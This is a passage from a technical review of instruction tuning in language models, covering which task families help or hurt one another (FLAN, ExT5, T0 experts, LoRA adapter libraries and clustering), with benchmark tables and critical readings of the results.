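| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 26.1 → 52.6 | 29.5 → 45.6 | 47.4 → 80.4 |
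| PaLM | 8 billion | 24.3 → 49.3 | 30.8 → 36.4 | 47.6 → 75.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 55.1 → 59.6 | 37.4 → 47.5 | 70.4 → 85.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 71.3 → 73.5 | 49.1 → 57.9 | 86.0 → 89.9 |

On MMLU, the 2021 pattern is nearly reversed. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM gains 25 points, while the largest PaLM gains two. Google's *Model Card for FLAN-T5 XXL* highlights a score of 75.2% on MMLU for the largest Flan-PaLM, but that model already scored above 71% before tuning.

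Wei and colleagues had suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity. That is hard to reconcile with a 250-million-parameter T5 gaining ten points on MMLU after training on 1,836 tasks. The decline in held-in scores beyond 200 tasks does look like a capacity limit, but it affects only the held-in tasks.

Differences in model design probably do not explain the reversal either. T5 has a different design from the LaMDA-PT models of 2021, but PaLM, like LaMDA-PT, was trained to continue text, and its 8-billion version gained too. More training tasks, mixed prompts and the change of test are all plausible causes. In 2021 the small models were tested on inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning with none of those families in training. On MMLU they are tested on multiple-choice questions after extensive training on multiple-choice questions.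 The 8-billion PaLM started at 24.3, about the score expected from guessing among four options, so some of its gain may come from learning how to answer such questions. Repeating the 2021 hold-outs with the 2022 recipe would settle this, but nobody has reported doing so.

Longpre and colleagues also ran a test closer to a new task in a familiar family. They trained T5 and Flan-T5 separately on five datasets from outside the collection: two inference sets (one of them medical), two question-answering sets and one that rates how similar two image captions are. Flan-T5 learned faster and reached higher scores. Where training data was scarce, Flan-T5 with no training on the task sometimes beat a fully trained T5. Of the paper's evaluations, the caption set is the closest to paraphrase detection, and neither average includes it.

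### What an MMLU or BBH average leaves out

The MMLU score is itself a macro average over 57 subjects, and tuning affects them very differently. Tuning the 11-billion-parameter T5 raised its average from 26.1 to 52.6. In the subject scores that Zhou and colleagues report, high-school psychology rose from 38.3 to 86.7 and geography from 22.7 to 72.7, while physics stayed at 17.6 and statistics at 34.8. College chemistry fell from 50.0 to 25.0. These scores come from small validation sets. College chemistry has only eight questions, so its 25-point drop amounts to two questions. The contrast between psychology, which has 60 questions, and the quantitative subjects is more credible.

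BBH averages can also hide opposite changes. Renduchintala and colleagues split BBH into language tasks and algorithmic ones, such as two-digit arithmetic. In one comparison, with 50,000 training examples, their mixture scored higher than random sampling on the language tasks (46.7 against 41.3) but lower on the algorithmic tasks (20.1 against 26.5). The overall BBH averages were less than a point apart, at 31.8 and 32.6.

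Both benchmarks, like the training data, also favour short answers that a program can check. Yi Tay, who worked on the Flan models at Google, describes the approach in *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2* as instruction tuning on "academic tasks for academic tasks". In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of twelve instruction datasets. A sample of 100,000 examples from Flan-v2 gave the best MMLU score of the twelve, raising it from 42.3 to 50.6. BBH rose by only 1.5 points, and the score for writing working programs fell from 28.6 to 16.8. On open-ended requests, GPT-4 as judge preferred the tuned model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model only 3.2% of the time. That figure probably overstates the weakness, because the judge favours long and varied answers and those in Flan-v2 average 31 tokens, but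 this preference does not explain the fall in the programming score.

Researchers still train on Flan-v2 and test on MMLU and BBH. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) does so with a pool that also includes reasoning and chat data, and describes the pool as containing "no obvious in-domain data" for its target tests. But the full Flan 2022 collection contains multiple-choice exam questions, so a gain on MMLU from this data is weak evidence that a model generalises across task families.

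## Which families help or hurt one another

To find out which task families help or hurt one another, researchers have to train models on single families or pairs of them and compare the scores. Holding out a family or adding families one at a time, as Wei and colleagues did with FLAN, doesn't show this. Training on one task can raise or lower a model's score on another, and a drop is called negative transfer.

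### Transfer between single datasets

Researchers were studying which tasks help or hurt one another before instruction tuning. In intermediate-task training, they tune a pretrained model on one dataset, tune it again on a second, and check whether the first round improved the score on the second dataset. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, ran more than 3,000 combinations of tasks and amounts of data across 33 datasets. Similarity between the two tasks mattered a great deal, particularly when training data was scarce. They also condensed each dataset into a "task embedding", a list of numbers they could use to predict which datasets would be good to tune on before a new task.

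Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset and then on a second. CosmosQA and HellaSwag, which need fairly complex inference, tended to work best as the first dataset. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in hidden words, and the tuned models that did well on the second dataset were also the ones that still did well on tests resembling that pretraining. A bad intermediate task may therefore hurt by making the model forget what it learned in pretraining, whatever skill the task teaches.

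### ExT5: training families in pairs

In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) studied task families rather than single datasets. They assembled ExMix, a collection of 107 English tasks with 18 million labelled examples, and chose three datasets to represent each of eight families.

| Family | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSum, WikiLingua |
| Dialogue | Schema-guided dialogue, Wizard of Wikipedia, TOP |
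| Natural language inference | ANLI, MNLI, αNLI |
| Classification (sentiment, emotion, toxicity) | IMDb, GoEmotions, Civil Comments |
| Semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formal query) | ATIS, GEO, COGS |
| Commonsense reasoning | PIQA, SocialIQA, Winogrande |
| Closed-book question answering | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, BoolQ, TweetQA |

ExMix contains paraphrase datasets, but paraphrase detection is not one of the eight families. Translation is missing from the collection altogether.

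For every pair of families, Aribandi and colleagues tuned a 250-million-parameter T5 for 200,000 steps, drawing half of the examples from each family. They also tuned a model on each family alone and scored it after 100,000 steps, when it had seen as many examples of that family as a paired model does in its full run, and again after 200,000 steps, when it had trained for as long as a paired model.

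The next table shows how many points each family (column) gained or lost when trained with a partner family (row), compared with training alone for 100,000 steps. The changes are computed from the published scores.

| Partner | Summ. | Dialogue | Inference | Classif. | Parsing | Common-sense | Closed-book | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | – | −0.8 | −4.5 | 0.0 | +6.2 | −6.3 | −6.8 | +2.4 |
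| Dialogue | +1.2 | – | −1.3 | 0.0 | +3.5 | −4.2 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| Inference | +0.7 | +2.0 | – | +0.2 | +5.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +3.5 |
| Classification | +1.6 | +1.6 | +1.8 | – | +4.0 | −3.0 | −1.8 | +2.3 |
| Semantic parsing | +1.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −0.3 | – | −10.4 | −2.2 | +0.6 |
| Commonsense | +1.4 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +4.2 | – | +1.8 | +3.1 |
| Closed-book QA | +1.9 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +3.1 | −1.4 | – | +3.4 |
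| Reading comprehension | +1.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +4.9 | −1.6 | −4.4 | – |
| *Score alone, 100,000 steps* | 27.9 | 38.6 | 64.9 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 68.2 | 14.7 | 62.9 |
| *Score alone, 200,000 steps* | 29.4 | 39.8 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 20.0 | 65.6 |

The family under test matters at least as much as its partner. Summarisation, semantic parsing and reading comprehension gained from all seven partners, while commonsense reasoning lost with all seven. Semantic parsing may have gained simply because the extra data reduced overfitting, which almost any partner might have done. Its three datasets hold fewer than 30,000 training examples, so the model trained on them alone went over each example hundreds of times.

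Inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering helped the most, each raising scores on six of the other seven families. Summarisation was the most harmful, and it cut the closed-book score from 14.7 to 7.8. The effects weren't always mutual. Closed-book question answering raised reading comprehension by 3.4 points, but reading comprehension lowered closed-book question answering by 4.4.

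Aribandi and colleagues count 21 of the 56 effects as negative by this comparison, and 38 when the single-family model trains for the full 200,000 steps, though the printed scores give 22 and 40. With equal total training, no partner improved inference, commonsense reasoning or closed-book question answering, so a model needed for only one of those families would have been better trained on that family alone.

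Across these models, scores on the datasets in the inference family mostly rose and fell together. But in the dialogue family, the models that did better on schema-guided dialogue did worse on Wizard of Wikipedia, so the dialogue column averages effects that partly cancel.

### From pairs to a whole mixture

Aribandi and colleagues then tried to use the pairwise results to build a better mixture. They ranked the families by the average relative gain each gave to the others. The top four were commonsense reasoning (+4.7%), inference (+4.3%), classification (+1.4%) and closed-book question answering (+1.2%), and summarisation came last (−6.9%). They mixed 48 tasks from the top four families into T5's pretraining on web text, tuned the resulting model on SuperGLUE, and compared it with models whose pretraining included other sets of tasks.

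| Tasks mixed into pretraining | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| 48, from the four best families | 76.4 |
| 55, picked at random (mean of three draws) | 77.0 |
| All 107 | 79.9 |

The selected mixture beat no mixture by only 0.3 points and did worse than random choice. That gain came from COPA, which rose from 60 to 75 on a validation set of 100 questions, while no other SuperGLUE dataset improved.

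One likely reason for the failure is how the ranking was calculated. The published gains match, to within 0.2 of a percentage point, those obtained by comparing each partner with the average partner instead of with training alone. They are also relative, so closed-book question answering, where scores are very low, counts heavily. Pairing it with commonsense reasoning gave a score of 16.5 against an average of 12.7. That 30% gain accounts for about nine tenths of commonsense reasoning's lead in the ranking.

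The two experiments also differ in the stage of training. The pairs were used to fine-tune a pretrained model, whereas the mixtures were part of pretraining, alongside a large amount of ordinary text. Aribandi and colleagues conclude that negative transfer in fine-tuning doesn't necessarily carry over to pretraining.

The full mixture had an advantage on this test because ExMix includes SuperGLUE's training data. Some of the lead remained without that data. In a separate run with a larger model, Aribandi and colleagues removed SuperGLUE from ExMix, and after 200,000 steps the model scored 85.3, against 83.8 for ordinary T5.

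With 512 examples per training batch, adding tasks raised the score from 75.8 with 30 random tasks to 77.6 with 80 and 79.9 with all 107. With 128 examples per batch, the score was almost the same with no tasks (75.4) as with all 107 (75.6).

Gains on tasks outside ExMix were very uneven. The small model's score on ARC-challenge rose from 26.5 to 36.4, but translation from English improved by less than one BLEU point for each of German, French and Romanian. ExMix has plenty of question answering and no translation, so the benefit looks much larger for families close to the training tasks.

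### One joint model against a specialist for each task

ExT5's families only partly overlap with FLAN's. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, used FLAN's twelve. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the Flan 2021 datasets together, leaving out the miscellaneous family, and tuned a separate control model on each dataset alone. The table averages their scores by family, mixing accuracy and F1 for the question-answering families and using BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for summarisation and struct-to-text. The differences are calculated from the unrounded means.

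| Family (test sets) | Joint model | Controls | Difference | Sets where the joint model leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference resolution (3) | 70.2 | 63.2 | +7.0 | 2 |
| Commonsense reasoning (4) | 79.8 | 78.4 | +1.3 | 2 |
| Closed-book question answering (4) | 53.5 | 52.2 | +1.3 | 2 |
| Sentiment analysis (4) | 67.8 | 68.1 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Translation (8) | 51.7 | 53.0 | −1.3 | 1 |
| Struct-to-text (4) | 53.6 | 55.0 | −1.4 | 0 |
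| Reading comprehension with commonsense (2) | 75.9 | 77.6 | −1.7 | 0 |
| Summarisation (11) | 28.9 | 31.4 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Reading comprehension (6) | 60.3 | 62.9 | −2.6 | 0 |
| Paraphrase detection (4) | 75.6 | 79.4 | −3.7 | 0 |
| Natural language inference (10) | 69.2 | 74.7 | −5.5 | 2 |

The joint model scored higher than the control on only 11 of the 60 test sets. On ANLI's third round it scored 47.5 against the control's 54.1. In translation, the control's lead ranged from zero for English–French (both scored 59.3) to 4.2 points for English–Turkish (39.4 against 43.6). The joint model fell furthest behind the controls on inference and paraphrase detection, even though its training mixture included both families, which Wei and colleagues thought too close to separate.

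Much of the inference gap comes from CB, where the joint model scored 49.6 and the control 83.2. Without CB, the gap shrinks to 2.4 points. CB's few examples were a tiny part of the joint mixture. But the joint model's largest gains were also on small datasets: DPR (+12.6), WSC273 (+8.5), COPA (+6.6) and ARC-challenge (+6.3). Having few examples can make a dataset benefit from the others, or it can make the model learn that dataset poorly because the others outnumber it.

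Negative transfer may not explain all of the shortfall. The joint model and the controls each used a single LoRA adapter of rank 8, but the joint model's adapter had to serve about 60 datasets. Training length also differed, at up to 100,000 steps for the joint model and 10,000 for each control. A joint model with a larger adapter might close some of the gap.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to find out where in the network the joint model becomes specialised. Llama 2 processes a prompt in 32 successive layers, and at each layer they recorded the vector of numbers that the model computes at the prompt's last token. For one task, these vectors show which prompts a model treats as alike. They then compared the joint model with that task's control using centred kernel alignment:

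CKA = tr(K_J K_C) / √( tr(K_J K_J) · tr(K_C K_C) )

K_J is the centred matrix of similarities between every pair of prompts in the joint model, and K_C is the corresponding matrix for the control. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of 1 means that both models arrange the prompts in the same way.

In layers 1 to 9, the joint model was often less similar to the controls than untuned Llama 2 was, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as learning general features that many tasks share. In layers 10 to 15, it became very similar to all the controls, and it stayed fairly similar up to layer 32. On the held-out miscellaneous tasks, they could not find the stage seen in layers 10 to 15, but from the middle layers upwards the joint model became as similar to the controls as the untuned model was, and then more similar.

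They also compared the controls with untuned Llama 2. Similarity was high for closed-book question answering, commonsense reasoning, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis, and low for translation, summarisation, struct-to-text, coreference and reading comprehension. They conclude that pretraining already encodes the first four families well. High similarity can also mean that tuning on the task changed the model very little. It doesn't guarantee equal performance, since every summarisation control beat the joint model despite the close match in the upper layers.

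### Specialists on tasks they never saw

A control model has an advantage on the task it trained on. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, tested whether specialists could also beat a jointly tuned model on unseen tasks. They froze a 3-billion-parameter T5 and trained one adapter, which they call an expert, for each of the 296 prompts in 36 of T0's training datasets. They compared these experts with T0-3B, the T0 model of the same size, on T0's eleven held-out datasets.

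Only seven of the 296 experts beat T0-3B on average. The best one was trained on a single prompt for CosmosQA, which Pruksachatkun and colleagues had found so useful in 2020. The table gives family means calculated from the dataset scores.

| Held-out family (test sets) | T0-3B | CosmosQA expert | Retrieved expert | Best expert for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (5) | 42.3 | 41.6 | 41.8 | 52.5 |
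| Sentence completion (3) | 62.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 81.8 |
| Coreference resolution (2) | 58.0 | 56.8 | 61.9 | 65.1 |
| Word sense (1) | 51.3 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| *All 11 datasets* | 51.4 | 54.6 | 53.5 | 63.4 |

The CosmosQA expert leads by 3.2 points entirely because of sentence completion, and it is slightly behind in the other three families. CosmosQA asks the model to choose the most plausible answer about an everyday situation, which is close to choosing the most plausible end to a story. The case for one specialist over joint training on 296 prompts is therefore much narrower than it looks from the average.

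Jang and colleagues also picked this expert by its score on the test datasets, and the best of 296 will look good partly by luck. Its score on 13 BIG-bench tasks that they didn't use to pick it is a fairer check. It averaged 48.1 on those tasks against T0-3B's 46.8, but scored higher on only six of the 13. Picking by test score is a bigger problem in the "best expert for each dataset" column, where they picked a winner separately for each test set.

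For each new task, Jang and colleagues took 32 unlabelled examples, found the most similar training examples, and used the expert most often linked to them. This retrieved expert beat T0-3B by 2.1 points on the eleven datasets but trailed it by 5.4 points on eight text-generation tasks. No single expert did well on both kinds of task. The expert trained on summarising chat messages did best on the generation tasks, beating T0-3B by 6.8 points, but trailed it by 9.2 points on the eleven datasets.

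On new examples from the training tasks, the retrieved expert scored 57.7, against 47.3 for T0-3B and 50.0 for the 11-billion-parameter T0. The gain was large in topic classification (from 60.0 to 96.5) and closed-book question answering (from 24.7 to 51.9), and almost nil in summarisation. Paraphrase detection got worse, falling from 76.6 to 73.0. In closed-book question answering, the retrieved expert also beat the one trained on the tested prompt and dataset, which scored 43.2, so the expert trained on a task is not always the best one available for it.

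Jang and colleagues note that they did not test any jointly tuned model with more than 11 billion parameters, and that larger models may suffer less from negative transfer.

### Measurements in newer models

In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on one dataset at a time and tested each version on the others. The datasets include MNLI, which covers inference, and PAWS, which covers paraphrase, so the study is relevant to whether these two kinds of data need to be held out together.

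| Tuned on | PAWS (paraphrase) | MNLI (inference) | Flipkart (sentiment) | IMDB (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3 | 33.3 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| PAWS | 70.1 | 34.9 | 12.1 | 46.8 |
| MNLI | 57.7 | 69.5 | 5.9 | 53.5 |
| IMDB | 55.4 | 34.0 | 85.6 | 91.5 |
| Amazon reviews (sentiment) | 55.5 | 39.1 | 40.0 | 69.1 |
| Toxic comments | 56.4 | 35.7 | 83.9 | 51.0 |

Training on MNLI raised the PAWS score by 11 points, but training on film reviews, shopping reviews or toxic comments raised it by 9 to 10. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from giving short answers or favouring one label, rather than from transfer from inference to paraphrase. Training on PAWS left the MNLI score near chance, and training on Amazon reviews helped it more. This gives some support to Sanh and colleagues' decision to keep paraphrase data in T0's training mixture, at least for a small model tuned on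 one dataset.

In sentiment analysis, a dataset's family can be a poor guide to whether tuning on it will help. Tuning on Amazon reviews lowered the score on Flipkart reviews by 24 points, while tuning on toxic comments raised it by 20. Tuning on MNLI and PAWS reduced the Flipkart score to nearly zero. Krishna and colleagues trace some of these effects to the distribution of labels. When they raised the share of negative reviews in Flipkart's training data from about 20% to 50%, tuning on Flipkart improved the IMDB score by 6 points instead of 26.

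Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, tuned nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned each on one of four multiple-choice benchmarks in one of eleven languages, using at most 300 examples, and tested it on all the others. When the benchmark changed but the language stayed the same, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points and a median of 0.2, and 11% of the cases lost a point or more. Scores on a version of MMLU rose after tuning on any of the other benchmarks, but tuning on it gave the others almost no gain. The choice of test benchmark explained 49% of the variation in these cross-task effects, and the choice of training benchmark explained 2%. The ExT5 table has a similar pattern, with some columns positive throughout and one negative throughout.

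Other researchers have returned to ExT5's unsuccessful attempt to choose a mixture of training tasks. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, 2025) calculates how similar tasks are to one another and sets each task's share of the training data accordingly. With 25,000 training examples, one similarity measure gave a BBH score of 41.0 and another gave 34.5, compared with 35.0 for equal shares. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) applies the approach to 309 tasks and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one of its learned mixtures drops about a third of the tasks. Similarity is the same in both directions, though, so it can't capture a case where task A helps task B but B hurts A.

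Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, measured the direction of transfer in mixtures. They had GPT-5-mini write eight types of exercise, such as definitions, multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and critiques of methods, from 110 papers on motor control. Then they tuned Qwen3 and Mistral models on 6,000 examples at a time, split equally among some of the types, and tested them on a type left out of the mixture. For each left-out type they fitted

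y = μ + Σ β_S z_S

where y is the accuracy, μ is a constant, z_S is 1 if type S is in the mixture and 0 if not, and β_S is the effect of adding S. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, while replacing an average type with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2. Critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9.7 points. Training on all seven other types took the multi-hop score from 20% to only 22%, and a mixture of the four types that the fit favoured reached 34%.

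In the formula, the number of tasks in a mixture is the sum of the z_S, so a fixed bonus per task is indistinguishable from a higher average β_S. When scores rise with the number of tasks, as in FLAN, ExT5 and Flan 2022, the average added task helped, but this is weak evidence for adding every task. Some of the tasks may have done harm, which would fit the early peak that Renduchintala and colleagues saw after adding a few well-chosen ones.

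Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before training the mixtures. The average error was 2.3 points, against 6.2 for assuming that the choice of mixture made no difference. Aribandi and colleagues had much less success with pairs, perhaps because they measured effects in fine-tuning but then built a pretraining mixture, and because they wanted one mixture to suit every task. In the newer method, a mixture with fewer types contains more examples of each, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples. The effects were similar in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but they agreed only weakly with those from a second, much smaller corpus of cancer abstracts (correlation 0.55 at best).

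## Do tasks group by family inside the model? 256 Flan tasks and their adapters

People defined the task families by what a model has to do in each dataset, but a model might group the tasks differently. Researchers have tested this by training a separate LoRA adapter on each of 256 Flan-v2 tasks and grouping the tasks whose adapters had similar weight changes. One group combines inference and paraphrase detection, much as Wei and colleagues did by hand. Another mixes film reviews, German translation and news summaries.

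### From 256 adapters to ten

The library of adapters comes from Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*. They worked mainly with Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters, and repeated the work on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. To save compute, they left out the 1,000-plus tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and used at most 10,000 examples of each remaining task.

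The 256 tasks come from far fewer datasets because each template in the material from T0's collection counts as a separate task. Three reading-comprehension sources, ROPES, Quoref and DuoRC, supply 41 of the 256 tasks.

The method, which Ostapenko and colleagues call model-based clustering, starts by training one adapter per task. It then strings all the numbers in an adapter into one long vector θ, compresses the vectors, and compares every pair of tasks i and j:

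similarity(i, j) = (θᵢ · θⱼ) / (‖θᵢ‖ ‖θⱼ‖)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The k-means algorithm then sorts the tasks into a chosen number of groups, placing tasks together if they resemble the same other tasks. The researchers then train one new adapter per group on the group's pooled data. The first stage uses 40% of the training budget and the second uses 60%.

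The method assumes that tasks with similar adapters benefit from sharing one. To check this, Ostapenko and colleagues took pairs of tasks and trained adapters on each task alone and on both together. The more similar the separate adapters were, the more the pair gained from joint training. This supports the library only indirectly, because the adapters in this experiment changed the model's feed-forward layers, while the library's adapters change the attention layers.

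K-means always returns the number of groups the user specifies, whether or not the tasks form natural groups. Ostapenko and colleagues chose ten because it gave the best results on Phi-2, both on validation data and on the tests they used to evaluate the method.

### What the ten groups contain

The table summarises the groups on Phi-2.

| Group | Main members | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ROPES, 12 templates | reading comprehension |
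| 2 | SST-2, IMDB, Yelp; XSum, CNN/DailyMail; German, French and Spanish translation; WebNLG; AG News | sentiment, summarisation, translation, struct-to-text, topic classification |
| 3 | Adversarial QA, WikiHop, SQuAD v2, DROP, ReCoRD | mostly reading comprehension |
| 4 | WikiBio, E2E; Multi-News; Romanian and Turkish translation | struct-to-text, summarisation, translation |
| 5 | CB, WNLI, QNLI; WSC, DPR; COPA; WikiQA | inference, coreference, commonsense, question answering |
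| 6 | DuoRC and Quoref, 27 templates | reading comprehension |
| 7 | ANLI, MNLI, SNLI, RTE; MRPC, QQP, PAWS, STS-B | inference and paraphrase |
| 8 | SciQ, QASC, QuaRTz, CoS-E | multiple-choice questions, with and without a passage |
| 9 | RACE, QuAIL, MultiRC | reading comprehension with answer options |
| 10 | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions, HotpotQA; SQuAD v1 | mostly closed-book question answering |

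Group 7 is the closest match to FLAN's scheme. It contains all four of FLAN's paraphrase datasets and four of its seven inference datasets, which supports holding the two families out together. It also contains WiC, the word-sense dataset that T0 held out as its own family, and templates that ask for an explanation of a commonsense answer.

Reading comprehension tasks are spread over several groups, often by dataset. Group 6 includes templates for answering a question, writing a new question and writing a title, so its members share the source text more than the type of work. CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with written explanations, is instead split by type of work, with the templates for writing an explanation in group 7 and those for choosing an answer in group 8.

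Wording seems to matter too. The library's four templates for DBpedia, a task in which the model names the topic of an encyclopedia entry, ended up in three different groups. SQuAD v1 and SQuAD v2 are also in different groups, although most of their questions have the same source.

In group 5, WNLI joins two coreference datasets, WSC and DPR, which makes sense because WNLI and WSC both derive from Winograd schemas. But the grouping may instead reflect small training sets. CB, COPA, WSC and WNLI each have fewer than 700 training examples, and all the adapters started from the same initial values, so those that changed little in training would resemble each other. QNLI, which is much larger, doesn't fit this explanation, and Ostapenko and colleagues don't test it.

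The groups also change with the model. On Mistral, ANLI shares a group with MRPC, film reviews, and French and German translation. MNLI and RTE are in a second group with AG News and SQuAD, and CB is in a third. A few combinations appear on both models, including DuoRC with Quoref, RACE with QuAIL, and Natural Questions with TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

### Does it matter which tasks share an adapter?

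Ostapenko and colleagues tested the Phi-2 adapters on ten benchmarks that they removed from the training tasks or that were never among them. Three cover commonsense (PIQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande), four cover question answering (BoolQ, OpenbookQA and the two ARC sets), two cover programming (HumanEval and MBPP), and the last is BBH. Where a result in the table uses several adapters, the researchers averaged them into one, so every question gets the same mixture.

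| Training on the 256 tasks | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 65.5 |
| One adapter per task | 64.8 |
| Ten adapters, examples divided at random | 64.8 |
| Ten adapters, tasks grouped by the model's internal representation of their text | 66.1 |
| Ten adapters, tasks grouped at random | 66.4 |
| Ten adapters, tasks grouped by adapter weights | 67.1 |

Grouping by weights beats the single joint adapter by 1.6 points, but random grouping beats it by 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.7 between the two groupings. With only one pass over the training data, that difference is 0.3 points (66.7 for grouping by weights and 66.4 for random grouping). The scores have no error bars, so a gap that small may be noise.

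Ten adapters trained on a random split of individual examples, and so on much the same mixture, perform worse than the joint adapter. Keeping each task whole therefore seems to matter more than choosing which tasks to group it with.

The study didn't train one adapter for each of FLAN's families, so it has no comparison with human judgement, although one would have been easy to add. The gap between random grouping and the best grouping is only 0.7 points, so I would expect families to score near that range, but the experiment doesn't rule out a better or worse result.

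The gains are also hard to explain as specialists handling their own kind of task. The largest gain over the joint adapter was 3.9 points on MBPP, a programming benchmark, but none of the ten groups contains programming tasks. The next largest were on BBH (3.2) and BoolQ (2.7), while scores on PIQA, HellaSwag and OpenbookQA fell slightly. If the groups worked as specialists, picking the right ones for each question should help. Ostapenko and colleagues tried this with Arrow, which favours the adapters whose main direction of change aligns best with the input. It raised the average score by 0.3 points on Phi-2 and lowered it by 0.7 on Mistral.

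The weight-based groups do better on 12 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, each from a different category. With no further training, the averaged group adapters scored 44.4 on ROUGE-L with Phi-2, against 39.3 for the joint adapter. One task, which rose from 39.4 to 77.9, accounts for more than three of those five points. With Mistral, the gain was about the same (50.6 against 45.6) but was spread over most of the tasks.

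Random grouping did well again when the researchers trained the adapters further on those 12 tasks. With a tenth of the training data, Phi-2 scored 56.4 starting from the joint adapter, 67.6 from randomly grouped adapters and 68.2 from the weight-based groups. With all the data, the random groups scored 76.7 and the weight-based groups 78.8. On Mistral, none of these starting points beat training a fresh adapter on the full data.

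### The same library in 2026

In March 2026, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues used the Phi-2 library again in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* to compare three ways of combining adapters: averaging their outputs (ensembling), averaging their weights (merging), and choosing a different combination for each input (routing). They measured loss on test examples from all 256 tasks. Loss is lower when the model gives the reference answers a higher probability. This is a held-in test, unlike the ten benchmarks above, which are held out.

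Of the 256 adapters, 58 (23%) were not the best available adapter for the task they had trained on. Jang and colleagues had seen a similar effect in closed-book question answering with T0's prompts. Picking the best adapter for each task from a well-chosen set of 150 gave an average loss as low as picking from all 256. Many tasks are thus close enough that their adapters can substitute for one another, which is unsurprising when a dozen of them are templates for the same dataset.

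The ten group adapters did better still. When each question went to its group's adapter, the average loss was lower than when it went to the adapter trained on exactly that task, so pooling data within a group helped on average. The single adapter trained on everything did worse than even a plain average of the ten.

In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues kept the groups but, instead of retraining, blended the existing adapters in each group with learned weights and learned to choose between the blends. This did worse than routing among the retrained adapters. They also blended pairs of adapters for different tasks in varying proportions, and for several pairs no blend did as well as using the right adapter for each question. Tasks whose adapters have similar weights may be worth training together, but their adapters are not interchangeable.

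The study doesn't compare its ten groups with random ones, so it can show that ten adapters are better than one, but not that these particular groups are better than others.

### Grouping by text instead of weights

Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, ignored task labels. They ran the examples from 256 Flan-v2 tasks through a sentence encoder, which turns text into a vector, and used k-means to sort the examples into ten groups. Two examples from one dataset could therefore go to different adapters. They tested the results on the same ten benchmarks.

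| Training | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| 256 adapters, one per task, averaged | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| Ten adapters, one per text group | 68.9 | 64.9 |

A method for merging the ten adapters, which separates what they share from what is specific to each, added another 0.2 points on Phi-3 and 0.1 on Mistral.

Joint training made Phi-3 worse, but two things weaken this as evidence that unrelated tasks interfere with one another. About two thirds of the drop comes from MBPP, where the score fell from 61.1 to 52.9, and without that test the gap is only half a point. Microsoft had also already tuned the starting model, Phi-3-mini-instruct, to follow instructions, and Su and colleagues suggest that the new training overwrote some of what it had learned. Mistral, which had not been instruction-tuned, gained 3.6 points from the same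 joint training.

The Mistral averages for the first three rows match those of Ostapenko and colleagues, and Zhan Su worked on both papers, so comparing the two ways of grouping is reasonable. Grouping by text scored 64.9 and grouping by weights scored 64.6. The weights seem to hold no information about useful groups beyond what is in the text of the examples, at least none that shows up on these benchmarks. Su and colleagues did not include a random grouping either.

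In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether labels matter. Their system, LoRAuter, keeps a catalogue of tasks, finds the best adapter for each using at most 200 labelled examples, and sends a new question to the adapters for the tasks it most resembles. They tested it on 48 Flan-v2 datasets with an adapter for each, defining tasks first by the real dataset labels and then by groups that k-means found in the examples. Scores are percentages of the score of the oracle adapter, which is the one trained on the tested task.

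| Model and test | Real labels | Automatic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, adapter for the task available | 101.2 | 101.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, adapter for the task available | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, task and its adapter removed | 88.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, task and its adapter removed | 86.8 | 87.1 |

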